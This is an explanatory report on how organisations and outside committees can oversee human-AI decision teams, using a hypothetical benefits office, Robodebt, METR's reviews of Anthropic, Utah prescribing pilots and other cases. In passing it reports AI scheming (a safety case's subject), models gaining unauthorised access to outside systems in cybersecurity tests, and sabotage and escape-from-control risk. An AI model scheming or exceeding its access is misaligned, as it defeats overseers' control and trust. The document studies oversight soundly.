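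At the second company, a pump manufacturer, service technicians and data analysts investigated unusual patterns detected by the AI together. When they understood the cause of a pattern, they added a rule for it to the company's conventional monitoring software. The next time the pattern occurred, staff could see which rule had triggered the alarm. The technicians and analysts also learned about each other's fields.

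Herrmann and a colleague, Pfeiffer, used this work to derive a set of practices that should accompany the AI. Managers have to decide who may reject or change its output, and set aside time during normal work to check it. Team leaders should prepare staff to challenge the AI and show appreciation when someone does. Other people affected by an override need to be able to understand it. For example, if an operator cancels an alarm, the service team has to know why. Someone must also test the AI after each change and judge whether staff's corrections were reasonable. If staff keep making the same correction, the organisation should consider changing the system so that they no longer have to.

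The car maker's staff disagreed about who should be allowed to adjust the system. Managers considered letting only a few "key users" do so, because they feared that operators would change the warning thresholds to spare themselves work. Operators worried that key users would be too far removed from the machines, and some interviewees expected them to be overloaded. The alternative was to let operators make provisional changes and have a team of operators, foremen and specialists review past cases to decide which to keep. This would use more of the operators' experience, but decisions might become informal and invisible to management. The benefits office could avoid both problems by letting any caseworker propose a change, testing it on past claims and recording the decision.

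The evidence for these practices is thin. The study of the car maker relied on company documents and four in-depth interviews, and neither case measured whether the practices led to better decisions. Herrmann and Pfeiffer did find similar management tasks in the literature on medical imaging, which suggests that the list is not specific to factories. In the interviews, some managers hoped to install the AI as just another tool, with minimal changes to the organisation. An office that did this could still have three lines on its chart, but staff in the first line would have no time to check anything.

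### How inside review fails

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments, used simple automation rather than AI, but it shows how review inside a benefits agency can fail. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, calculated a fortnightly average and compared it with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their average would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat their truthful reports of no income as a discrepancy.

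IIA-Australia's *RoboDebt's Real Lesson* (2026), an account of a panel discussion for internal auditors, reports that internal legal advice in 2014 indicated that the Robodebt scheme's method did not comply with the law. The scheme went ahead anyway and at its peak sent about 20,000 notices a week. The government eventually refunded about A$751 million and cancelled or wrote off roughly A$1.76 billion in alleged debts. The panel's moderator, Trish Hyde, judged that internal audit was never involved.

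The scheme's reviewers had a stake in its success. Darren O'Donovan, an academic on the panel, noted that the people who had to review and correct the scheme had also designed and introduced it. The pilot began only after the budget had been approved, which made it hard to change course. The rollout continued even though 60% of the people who received letters in the pilot did not engage with the agency. The risk plan ranked bad publicity above harm to recipients. In the hypothetical benefits office, a head of operations who had promised to clear 24,000 claims a year would face a similar conflict if asked to lead the review, because a caseworker who reads every recommended refusal carefully would look slow.

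Bad news also failed to reach the top. Staff raised concerns internally, but the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found no instance of frank and fearless advice to ministers. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Insight 1* describes how intimidating senior leaders discouraged staff from pointing out risks. O'Donovan noted that middle managers can either pass on or suppress what front-line staff tell them. A report can also become vaguer as it moves up, even when nobody intends to hide anything. A caseworker might complain of having two minutes for each refusal, the team leader might write that some claims are under time pressure, and the board might then read about "capacity challenges".

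Finally, so many people shared responsibility that each could assume someone else had acted. O'Donovan gave "I assumed it had been cleared" as a typical phrase. The commission often found no record of who had decided what, because officials had met without taking minutes or passed on decisions orally. APSC's *Executive summary* attributes the scheme to a relatively small number of public servants who made a series of poor decisions and lacked the courage and curiosity to challenge assumptions. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that a later taskforce found twelve public servants in breach of their code of conduct, after the harm had been done.

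Setting up three lines does not prevent these failures, and it may make the last one worse if each line relies on the others to have checked. The Chartered IIA's *The three lines of defence* warns that the model is no "silver bullet" and that internal audit can achieve little if it is badly placed in the organisation. Coordination between the lines is also rare. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% said their organisation had a mature system for coordinating such work. A simple precaution is to give every finding one named owner.

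### What insiders can do better

Insiders know the work, so they may notice a problem long before it appears in any statistics. A caseworker, for example, may realise that self-employed claimants are misreading one question on the new form. The Royal Commission wanted the agency to make more use of such knowledge. The Goulburn Post reported that the commission recommended "genuine and receptive" consultation with front-line staff on new programmes, and that senior executives spend some time in front-line roles.

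An organisation's own governance body can also act quickly. If recommendations on housing claims start to look odd on Monday, the office handling the claims can stop showing them to caseworkers on Tuesday. The developer may need weeks to find and correct the fault, and an outside auditor may not be due until the following year.

The governance body's greatest advantage is its authority over staffing and workload. Suppose a review finds that caseworkers skim the recommended refusals because they have too many claims to decide. Cutting each caseworker's daily load from about eleven claims to nine would mean employing just over twelve caseworkers instead of ten. The remedy is simple but costs two more salaries, so whoever controls the budget should not decide whether the problem exists.

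### A committee for the benefits office

A governance committee should combine this inside knowledge with some protection against the failures at Robodebt. In the benefits office, it could meet monthly under a chair who is not responsible for how many claims the office clears, such as the head of legal services. The members would be the compliance officer, the head of operations, a data analyst, an appeals officer, two caseworkers chosen by their colleagues, and someone from an organisation that represents claimants. The head of operations must be a member because operations will have to make many of the changes. The internal auditor should attend but not vote, to remain free to review the committee. The developer can answer questions but should leave before the committee decides.

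A standing agenda makes it harder to skip an awkward subject.

| Item | Who presents it | What the committee can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model, claim form, law or staffing | Data analyst | Whether a new version of the model goes into use |
| Sample of decided claims, with recommended refusals shown separately | Compliance officer | To reopen decisions or suspend recommendations on a type of claim |
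| Caseload, absences and time per claim | Head of operations | To lower the daily caseload or ask the board for more staff |
| Overrides and concerns, in the caseworkers' own words | The two caseworkers | To change instructions or ask the developer for a correction |
| Appeals and complaints | Appeals officer and claimants' representative | To search for other claims with the same error |
| Unfinished actions, each with a named owner and a date | Chair | To refer overdue actions to the board |

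The board should give the committee the power to suspend recommendations at once. The head of operations could appeal to the board, but the suspension would stand during the appeal. The full minutes should go to the board's audit committee every quarter, and the caseworkers should be free to attach their own note. One meeting a year could also serve as the management review required by ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

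Once a year, the internal auditor should check the committee itself. The auditor could ask caseworkers for ten concerns they have raised, then look for each one in the minutes, find out who took charge of it and check whether anything changed. If the caseworkers cannot think of ten, the auditor should find out whether they have stopped raising concerns.

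## Review by an independent audit committee

An independent audit committee does not have a product to sell or a caseload to clear, but it has no authority of its own. The benefits office's compliance officer can ask for any file, but the head of operations can refuse an outside committee access unless a law, a contract or the board requires the office to open its records. Whoever sets up the committee should therefore write down in advance who appoints its members, what they may see and what they may publish.

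The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, courts and fixed terms of office guard against officials who turn out to be incompetent or self-serving, so citizens can risk trusting them. Sztompka listed twelve such principles, which legal scholars writing about AI have condensed into six for human oversight. The fourth uses "competence" to mean legal authority rather than skill.

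| Principle | What it asks for | Known difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Written reasons for using the AI and for the form of oversight, with evidence that the oversight works | People disagree about what a fair result is, so a written case can suggest more certainty than exists |
| Periodical mandates | Fixed terms and rotation of reviewers | Reviewers leave just as they become skilled |
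| Collective decisions | Several reviewers instead of one | Groups can polarise or amplify their members' errors |
| Limited competence | Separate bodies with bounded powers that check one another | Power may pass from a more skilled body to a less skilled one |
| Justiciability and accountability | Appeals, complaints and liability for negligent oversight | People cannot use these rights without knowing how the oversight failed |
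| Transparency | Public information about how the oversight works and performs | Publication achieves little if lay people cannot follow it |

All the principles should help counter bad incentives. Their effect on skill is less certain, and rotation can reduce skill. The principles are based on reasoning about public institutions, not a trial, so they are best read as a list of choices a founder has to make.

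### Who appoints and pays the members

Reviewers who hope for a repeat commission have a reason to be lenient with the client. The risk is greatest when the organisation under review both chooses and pays them. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside the company and test its newest models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays for the work directly, although it said in the announcement that pooled or government money would be better and that neither yet existed. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool.

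A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among other requirements for evaluators, including holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. A large customer on a billion-dollar project seems unlikely to fully meet that requirement.

Reviewers can have social as well as financial ties to the developers they review. Anthropic has also given access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges points out that the accounting profession would generally consider auditors to have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited.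 Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

The social ties that critics object to partly reflect the small size of the field, since many people who understand AI companies have worked in or near one. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

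A parliamentary committee or the national audit office could appoint the members of the benefits office's audit committee and fund them from a budget fixed for their whole term. Neither the benefits office nor the developer should be able to dismiss them. If no public body will take this on, the benefits office could pay the full cost before the review starts into a fund that someone else administers, so that it can't cut the money after a bad report. Members should declare friendships and past jobs as well as shares.

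### What expertise they need

A doctor who works with a diagnostic AI has to know medicine and how to use the system, while an auditor of the same AI may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education. A committee that reviews a decision team needs both kinds of knowledge among its members, because it has to judge the decisions themselves as well as analyse them statistically.

Untrained reviewers may also favour the AI's answer. In experiments by Logg and colleagues, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's advice and their own judgement. A caseworker faces that choice, but an outside reviewer of a disputed claim chooses between the AI's answer and somebody else's, and may therefore side with the AI more readily than the caseworker would. A simple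 precaution is to label the two answers A and B and reveal their origin after the reviewer has decided.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what a review takes. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had published one about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total, to produce a single round of comments. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, but for some it was their first safety case.

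This review and METR's reviews of Anthropic examined a developer's claims about its models. They did not examine human-AI decision teams, so they do not show whether caseworkers catch the AI's mistakes. A committee can still learn from them how outside reviewers organise their work, obtain evidence and publish conclusions that the developer may dislike.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that the most experienced member lead the team and choose the other members to suit the case. New teams can hold a workshop with an outside expert and practise on a small case that another team has already finished, then compare results. A benefits committee could do the same with fifty old claims from a different office.

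The committee's six members might be a benefits lawyer, a statistician, a specialist in how people use software, a former caseworker from elsewhere, someone who has heard appeals, and someone who has claimed benefits. Four person-months would be about 3% of the 120 months that the office's ten caseworkers work in a year. That is manageable for an annual review, but the figure comes from a review of documents, and watching people work would take longer.

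### How long they serve

Reviewers who stay for many years get to know the managers and may come to share their view of what is reasonable, but those who leave after one year have barely learned how the system works. The scheme of six principles acknowledges this conflict between periodic mandates and skill, and suggests some rotation combined with a minimum standard of competence.

Staggered terms make the compromise easier. If the six members serve three years each and two are replaced every year, four of the six always have at least a year's experience. Each new member can work with a longer-serving one on their first review. The terms should not be renewable, because a member who wants a second term has to please whoever grants it.

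### How they decide

A group of reviewers, like a jury, offers some protection against a member who is careless or has a hidden interest in the result. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires at least two people to confirm an identification by certain biometric systems. Two people can check each other's work, but they have no majority to settle a disagreement.

Suppose that each reviewer judges a claim correctly 80% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated. Two reviewers will both be right on 64% of claims, both wrong on 4%, and at odds on the remaining 32%. With three reviewers, the majority is right in

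0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

or about 90% of cases. The gain disappears if the second and third reviewers simply agree with whoever speaks first, since the group is then right only as often as that person.

Barrett and colleagues organised their review to keep opinions separate for as long as possible. Each member first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Two members then took one branch of the argument each, checked every step, and criticised each other's findings. The team also advises reviewers to form their own view of how harm could arise before they read the developer's. Throughout the review, the team tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's natural wish to confirm that it was safe. They also wrote three "counter-cases" setting out the best arguments against the safety case's conclusion.

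The first reading was surprisingly productive. The members' initial notes, once pooled, already contained many of the problems that the team later developed in detail, and members with more experience found more. At the end, the team went back to those notes and found several significant points that nobody had followed up. Any committee could copy that last check with almost no effort. In a more elaborate exercise, two members weighed how strongly each piece of evidence supported each claim. This made them look harder at the evidence but produced no directly useful results.

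The benefits committee could divide into two panels of three. Each member would read a claim alone and record a verdict before the panel met. All six would vote on general conclusions, such as whether caseworkers really decide the refusals, and the report would include any dissent in the dissenter's own words.

### What they may demand

Outsiders can learn something from published documents alone. Stelling and colleagues scored AI developers' published safety policies against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Such a study can show that a promise is vague, but not whether the company keeps it. Similarly, a committee with only published documents could read the benefits office's rule that caseworkers must "consider all the evidence", but it couldn't tell whether they follow it.

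Barrett's team had slightly more information. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. But the reviewers could not establish whether the company had used the safety case to approve a model or had meant it only as research. Nor did they know which Google employees would use the model, or under what supervision. They spent part of their time reconstructing material that the developer might already have had. With closer contact, they write, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents first. A committee's charter should allow it to do this, so that an office cannot use up the reviewers' time by submitting incomplete files.

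METR's access to Anthropic has grown over about a year. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other material. METR said afterwards that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. Under terms announced in October 2026, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors (reported in Ukrainian by Сизов, 2026, in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

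A request for records can be useful even before the reviewer reads them, because staff may discover gaps while gathering them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests that found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while compiling transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Similarly, if a committee asked a benefits office for every overridden refusal, the office might find that one team's overrides had never been logged.

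Files do not show everything, so reviewers also have to talk to staff, who need to feel safe answering. A caseworker who expects trouble for criticising the system will probably say little.

The benefits committee should therefore be able to draw its own sample of claims, sit beside caseworkers while they work, and interview them without a manager in the room. The office should tell staff in writing what they may share with the committee, which should be nearly everything, and promise not to punish anyone for sharing it. The committee also needs answers from the developer but has no contract with it, so the office has to include a duty to answer the committee in the purchase agreement before it buys the system.

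### What they publish

METR's two most recent reviews of Anthropic, both of the risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026, differ sharply in their terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research.

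| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nothing else | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Where METR agreed | The risk was probably low | Catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low |
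| Where METR disagreed | The report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment | The models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

In October Anthropic had the stronger powers but did not use them. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. The review was still critical. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards. Examples missing from the public version of the report also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

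The November review drew on far more evidence, much of which readers could not see. METR had the right to state whether any finding depended significantly on material Anthropic had redacted, and the review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Readers can see that METR disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, but they cannot check any of METR's reasons that rest on private data.

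Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to this kind of trust. Cotra argues that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that it cannot develop standards while it relies on judgements others cannot inspect. Anthropic replies, in effect, that some information would help malicious actors or competitors. As a compromise, Barrett and colleagues propose that the developer state that further evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

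Anthropic's newer terms with METR partly achieve that. The company has given up its veto and may demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four AI companies, opens with a short statement, worth copying, that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

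METR tends to keep its earlier reviews public alongside the later ones. In March 2026, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two successive versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage, with an appendix on the differences between them. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review on automated research. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Readers can compare the two versions to see what changed after the company responded.

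A benefits office has far less reason for confidentiality than an AI developer. Claimants' personal details must stay private, and the office may want to keep its fraud checks confidential, but neither justifies withholding error rates or the committee's reasoning. The committee should publish its draft findings, the office's reply and the final version together, with a summary that claimants can understand. The office can correct factual errors within a fixed period, after which the committee publishes even if the office has not replied.

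### A board that reviews individual decisions

Meta's Oversight Board comes closer to reviewing a decision team. On Facebook and Instagram, software removes many posts automatically and passes a smaller number to human moderators. Users who disagree with the result can appeal to Meta and then to the Board, whose members come from a range of countries and professions. A panel of five decides whether the post should stand. Meta must carry out the ruling on that post but may decline the Board's wider recommendations. Meta finances the Board through a separate trust, which gives the Board some distance from the company.

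A Colombian case from 2022 shows how an outside body can find a fault in how people and software work together. A Meta moderator had wrongly added a cartoon of police violence to a bank of forbidden images, and software then removed matching posts. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank and the software kept removing it until the Oversight Board took up the case. The Board restored the post in the case and criticised the way the bank let one person's mistake lead to many wrongful removals.

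The same thing could happen in the benefits office. An appeals officer might reverse twenty refusals that all resulted from one misread question on the claim form, while the AI went on to recommend refusing the twenty-first claim for the same reason. Each reversal would look like proof that appeals worked. Only someone who read the cases together would notice that nobody had told the developer about the recurring error.

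However, the Board's method has a weakness because it depends on people who complain. The Board can take only a tiny share of the disputes users bring, and it hears little from those who gave up. Wrongly refused claimants often do not appeal, so a benefits committee has to draw its own sample of cases instead of relying on appeals.

The committee should probably not have the Board's power to overturn decisions either. Claimants already have a tribunal for that, and a committee that had decided claims would later have to audit its own work. The principle of limited competence suggests a narrower power to refer a claim back to the office, which must reopen it and report the result.

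### Standing committees in policing and health

A few public services have had permanent outside committees for their data projects. West Midlands Police in England set up an ethics committee in 2019 with the region's police and crime commissioner, the elected official who holds the force to account. The committee reads proposals for new analytical tools, questions the people who build them and publishes its advice. In 2020 it considered a tool meant to predict who would commit serious gun or knife violence. After the developers found and corrected a coding error, the tool was far less accurate than they had thought. The committee unanimously opposed further development in that form, and the project stopped.

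The committee only advises, so its influence depends on the force's willingness to listen and on how embarrassing it would be to ignore published advice. Here the tool did not work, so few managers would have defended it. The committee would find it harder to persuade the force to slow down a tool that worked well but that officers followed too readily. The committee can also best judge a tool before the force adopts it. To find out what officers do with a score two years after adoption, it would need case files and time with the officers.

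In 2016 DeepMind's health division, which was building software for British hospitals, appointed a panel of unpaid outside reviewers. They could investigate the division's work and publish what they found. They also had a budget to commission specialists, which they used to test the security of the software. The panel issued public reports in 2017 and 2018. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the health team would move to Google. The panel, which had belonged to the old corporate structure, came to an end, although the hospitals still had the software.

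The benefits office's committee should have a mandate to review benefits decisions, whichever supplier or department produces them. If the office changes developers or merges with another agency, that mandate should continue until the committee's term ends. Only the body that appointed the members should be able to close the committee early, and that body should have to publish its reasons and the committee's findings so far.

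## Setting the scope, timing and records of a review

A mandate entitles reviewers to examine the benefits office, but each review also needs terms of reference. These are a short written statement of what the reviewers will examine, what they will compare it with, which questions they will answer and which results will require action. The reviewers should settle these terms before anyone sees the data. If managers already know that caseworkers missed 40% of the system's wrong refusals, they can easily argue that 40% is acceptable.

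### What to fix in advance

A review should cover the whole decision process, from the claim form to the last chance to correct a mistake. In the benefits office, this includes the data that staff enter, the recommendation, the caseworker's decision, the letter to the claimant and any appeal. A reviewer who examined only the model might find that it handled every claim correctly as entered, but never learn that self-employed claimants had misread a question on the form.

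The reviewers also need a baseline. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers to list unsolved problems for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. They also wanted "deviation thresholds", the amounts of change that would trigger a review or a correction. The paper focuses on generative AI and collects practitioners' views without testing solutions, but a benefits office also needs to set a baseline and thresholds.

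The best baseline is a sample of claims that caseworkers decided before the system arrived. If the office kept no usable records from that time, experienced staff can decide some old claims again without seeing the recommendations. This is a weaker comparison, because two years with the system may have changed how they judge a claim.

The terms for the benefits office might include these questions.

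| Question | Compared with | Result that requires action | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do caseworkers correct wrong recommendations to refuse? | The last review | Catch rate below 50% | The governance committee suspends recommendations on that type of claim |
| Do they reject right recommendations? | The last review | More than 5% rejected | The team leader takes examples to the weekly case meeting |
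| Does the team decide better than either part alone? | Caseworkers without the AI; the AI without caseworkers | The team makes more mistakes than either | The committee changes who decides which claims |
| Do mistakes fall on particular claimants? | The office average | Any group has 1.5 times the average rate of wrong refusals | The developer and the committee trace the cause |

The figures are only examples. The office should choose its own based on how much harm a wrong refusal does, and record its reasons. The last column matters because participants told Rao and colleagues that organisations often have no clear plan for what to do when monitoring detects something odd. Reviewers may add questions during the review, but they should mark them as additions and still answer the original ones.

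### What a template can reveal

The template by Gaube and colleagues helps reviewers describe the process before they judge it. The first part covers the task and its risks, the AI system and its known weaknesses, the people who use it, and the organisation's rules. The second part covers the purpose, tools, staff and organisation of each kind of oversight. The third covers how, and how often, the overseers monitor the work, assess risks, make decisions and intervene.

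In one example, a company asks job applicants to record answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the recordings, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager checks individual applicants using a tool that warns of bad audio. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness.

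When the researchers wrote down the roles and decision thresholds, they saw that it could be unclear which of the two formally designated overseers was responsible, and concluded that the roles needed clearer definition. The completed form has other, similar gaps. The technician and the compliance officers may both stop the scoring model, but all the overseers act at their own discretion, and the form sets no numerical threshold at which anyone must stop it.

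The researchers completed the template themselves, for hiring and three other fields, so the exercise does not show that an ordinary office would spot the same problems. They recommend involving people who do the work as well as technical and governance specialists. The benefits office could also ask a caseworker, the team leader and the developer to complete the template separately. Any disagreement about who can stop the recommendations would be a finding for the reviewers to record.

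### Reviews by date and by event

Practitioners have not settled how often to review a system. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether reviews should happen on a schedule, in response to events, or both. In the literature, Rao and colleagues found a related question about what should trigger a new evaluation.

A review on a fixed date does not depend on someone noticing a problem first. If caseworkers gradually stop reading the evidence over an uneventful year, only a scheduled review would reveal this. However, if a faulty update arrives the day after an annual review, the office will decide 24,000 claims before the next one, compared with about 2,000 if it checks monthly.

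Reviews triggered by events can start sooner and have a likely cause to investigate. They depend on someone recognising the event and being willing to report it, so the terms should name the events and the people likely to see them first.

| Event | Who may notice first | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model | Developer | Claims on which the old and new versions disagree, before release and a month later |
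| Claims per caseworker rise by a fifth | Head of operations | Time per claim and overrides, before and after the rise |
| A cluster of complaints | Appeals officer | All claims with the same feature, including those nobody appealed |
| The tool takes on a new role | Caseworkers or the claimants' representative | Actual use against the use the office approved |

A lower threshold for complaints detects more faults but causes more false alarms. Suppose the office normally receives six independent complaints a month. Chance alone will produce nine or more in about 15% of months, so a threshold of nine would cause roughly two false alarms a year. A threshold of twelve would cause one about every four years. But if a fault raised the average to ten complaints a month, the higher threshold would be reached in only 30% of months, compared with 67% for the lower one. The appeals officer should also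 look at what the complaints have in common. Three about the same question on the form may deserve a review even if the monthly total is low.

A change in the system's role is the hardest event to notice because it can happen without anyone deciding on it. The employers that the ICO studied had bought tools to support hiring managers, who then rejected low-scoring candidates with little scrutiny. In the benefits office, the fraud team might start using the system's scores to choose whom to investigate. Each quarter, the governance committee should compare how people use the recommendations with the use it first approved.

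### Review that loosens in stages

In Utah, how closely an AI system is reviewed depends on how many patients it has served. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily exempt a company from certain rules to test an AI product under agreed safeguards. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the office allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with physicians checking its work in three stages. Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, was already running a similar pilot under terms set out in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

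| Stage | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription in advance | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| A physician reviews decisions afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| A physician checks a sample | Every week | 5–10% of renewals every month |

In the first stage, the physician exercises first-degree oversight and can stop a wrong prescription. From the second stage on, the patient may have taken the medicine before a physician reads the file. The physician has then left the decision team and become its reviewer, so the evidence for moving to the second stage should be strong.

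Utah has said little about what that evidence must be. The Doctronic agreement names measures for each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician, but sets no pass marks. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It also said Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second stage, but did not define the phrase. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) called the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook".

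Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the remaining cases, the first physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the file. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. When the AI declined to renew, physicians agreed 69% of the time and otherwise found it too cautious.

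The 97% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, which could only raise the figure. Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91 and the second approved about six of the other nine. A fairer check would also give the second physician some of the 91 approvals, without revealing the AI's recommendation or the first physician's answer. The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review.

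One of Doctronic's chief executives said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That may be sensible, given how often physicians found it too cautious, but earlier agreement rates would not apply to the tuned version. The count of patients should therefore start again, at least for the kinds of case the change affects. The share of decisions that physicians will review in the second stage also needs to be settled before that stage begins. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a check on 10% of cases, while the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients.

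A patient count is a poor test on its own. If Nolla's first 100 patients signed up within a week, the first stage would end before anyone knew whether the treatments had worked. Physicians should keep approving prescriptions in advance until they have written their own for a random share of patients before seeing the AI's, and someone outside the company has judged how harmful each disagreement could have been. The limit for potentially serious errors should be zero, although finding none in 100 patients would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

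The company should move to a weekly sample only after it has followed up patients for long enough to see side effects. By then, it should also have shown that physicians' later checks catch mistakes in time to reverse them, and that the AI has handled enough of the patients it is most likely to get wrong. Pregnant patients, for example, cannot use some acne treatments, and the first 500 patients may include very few who are pregnant.

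Every step should be reversible. The state can modify or cancel the Doctronic pilot if the company misses safety benchmarks, but officials may hesitate to use such a drastic power. It would be easier to agree in advance that physicians will resume approving similar cases after a serious error.

Nolla's terms offer some protection against a change in the AI's role. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to use the AI for twelve months, only as its approved proposal describes, and requires all parties to sign any amendment.

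The benefits office could use similar stages when it adopts a new version of its model, but it would have to count the right cases. It decides about 109 claims per working day, so a stage of 100 claims would end on the first day. If the model recommends refusing only two claims a day from self-employed people, a stage of 100 such claims would take ten weeks.

### A schedule for the benefits office

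The three outside reviewers can share the work as follows.

| When | Developer | Governance committee | Independent audit committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an update | Runs both versions on cases with known answers | Decides whether to adopt the new version | Receives the results |
| Every month | Checks for drift and compares the office with other customers | Reviews a sample of claims and its standing agenda | No routine task |
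| Every quarter | Reports faults and corrections to the governance committee | Compares actual use with approved use | Reads the minutes and the list of triggers; may bring its review forward |
| Every year | Explains all changes to the model | Reconsiders the thresholds | Draws its own sample, interviews staff and publishes a report |
| After a trigger | Starts looking for the cause within two working days | Decides the same day whether to suspend recommendations | Hears about it within a week |

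The internal auditor's yearly check of the governance committee should come six months after the independent review, so that the office never goes a full year without a thorough examination. The independent committee should choose which weeks to sample and keep them secret until they have passed. An extra review after a trigger should not postpone the annual one, because the trigger may concern only one type of claim.

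Any of the three reviewers, or any two caseworkers acting together, should be able to declare a trigger. The list of triggers should include false alarms and events that nobody followed up. If the list is empty after a year in which the developer released three updates, the office has not been using it.

### What an auditor can learn without access

The schedule works only if reviewers can obtain the records. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* describes an audit that had to proceed without them. Spanish police use the VioGén software to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer interviews the woman and then answers 35 questions. The software weights the answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme, which largely determines how much protection she receives.

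From 2018, Eticas repeatedly offered the Spanish government a free, confidential internal audit. Officials welcomed the idea but did not accept the offer. In 2021, Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of abuse. The auditors reverse-engineered the system, working out from the outside how it operates, and interviewed women who had been through the process.

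In the interviews, more than 80% of the women reported difficulties with the questionnaire, which many people have to answer while still in shock, and only 35% had been told their risk level. A log of scores would not have shown these problems. A reviewer with full access to the software but no contact with these women could have checked the score calculations without questioning the answers used in them.

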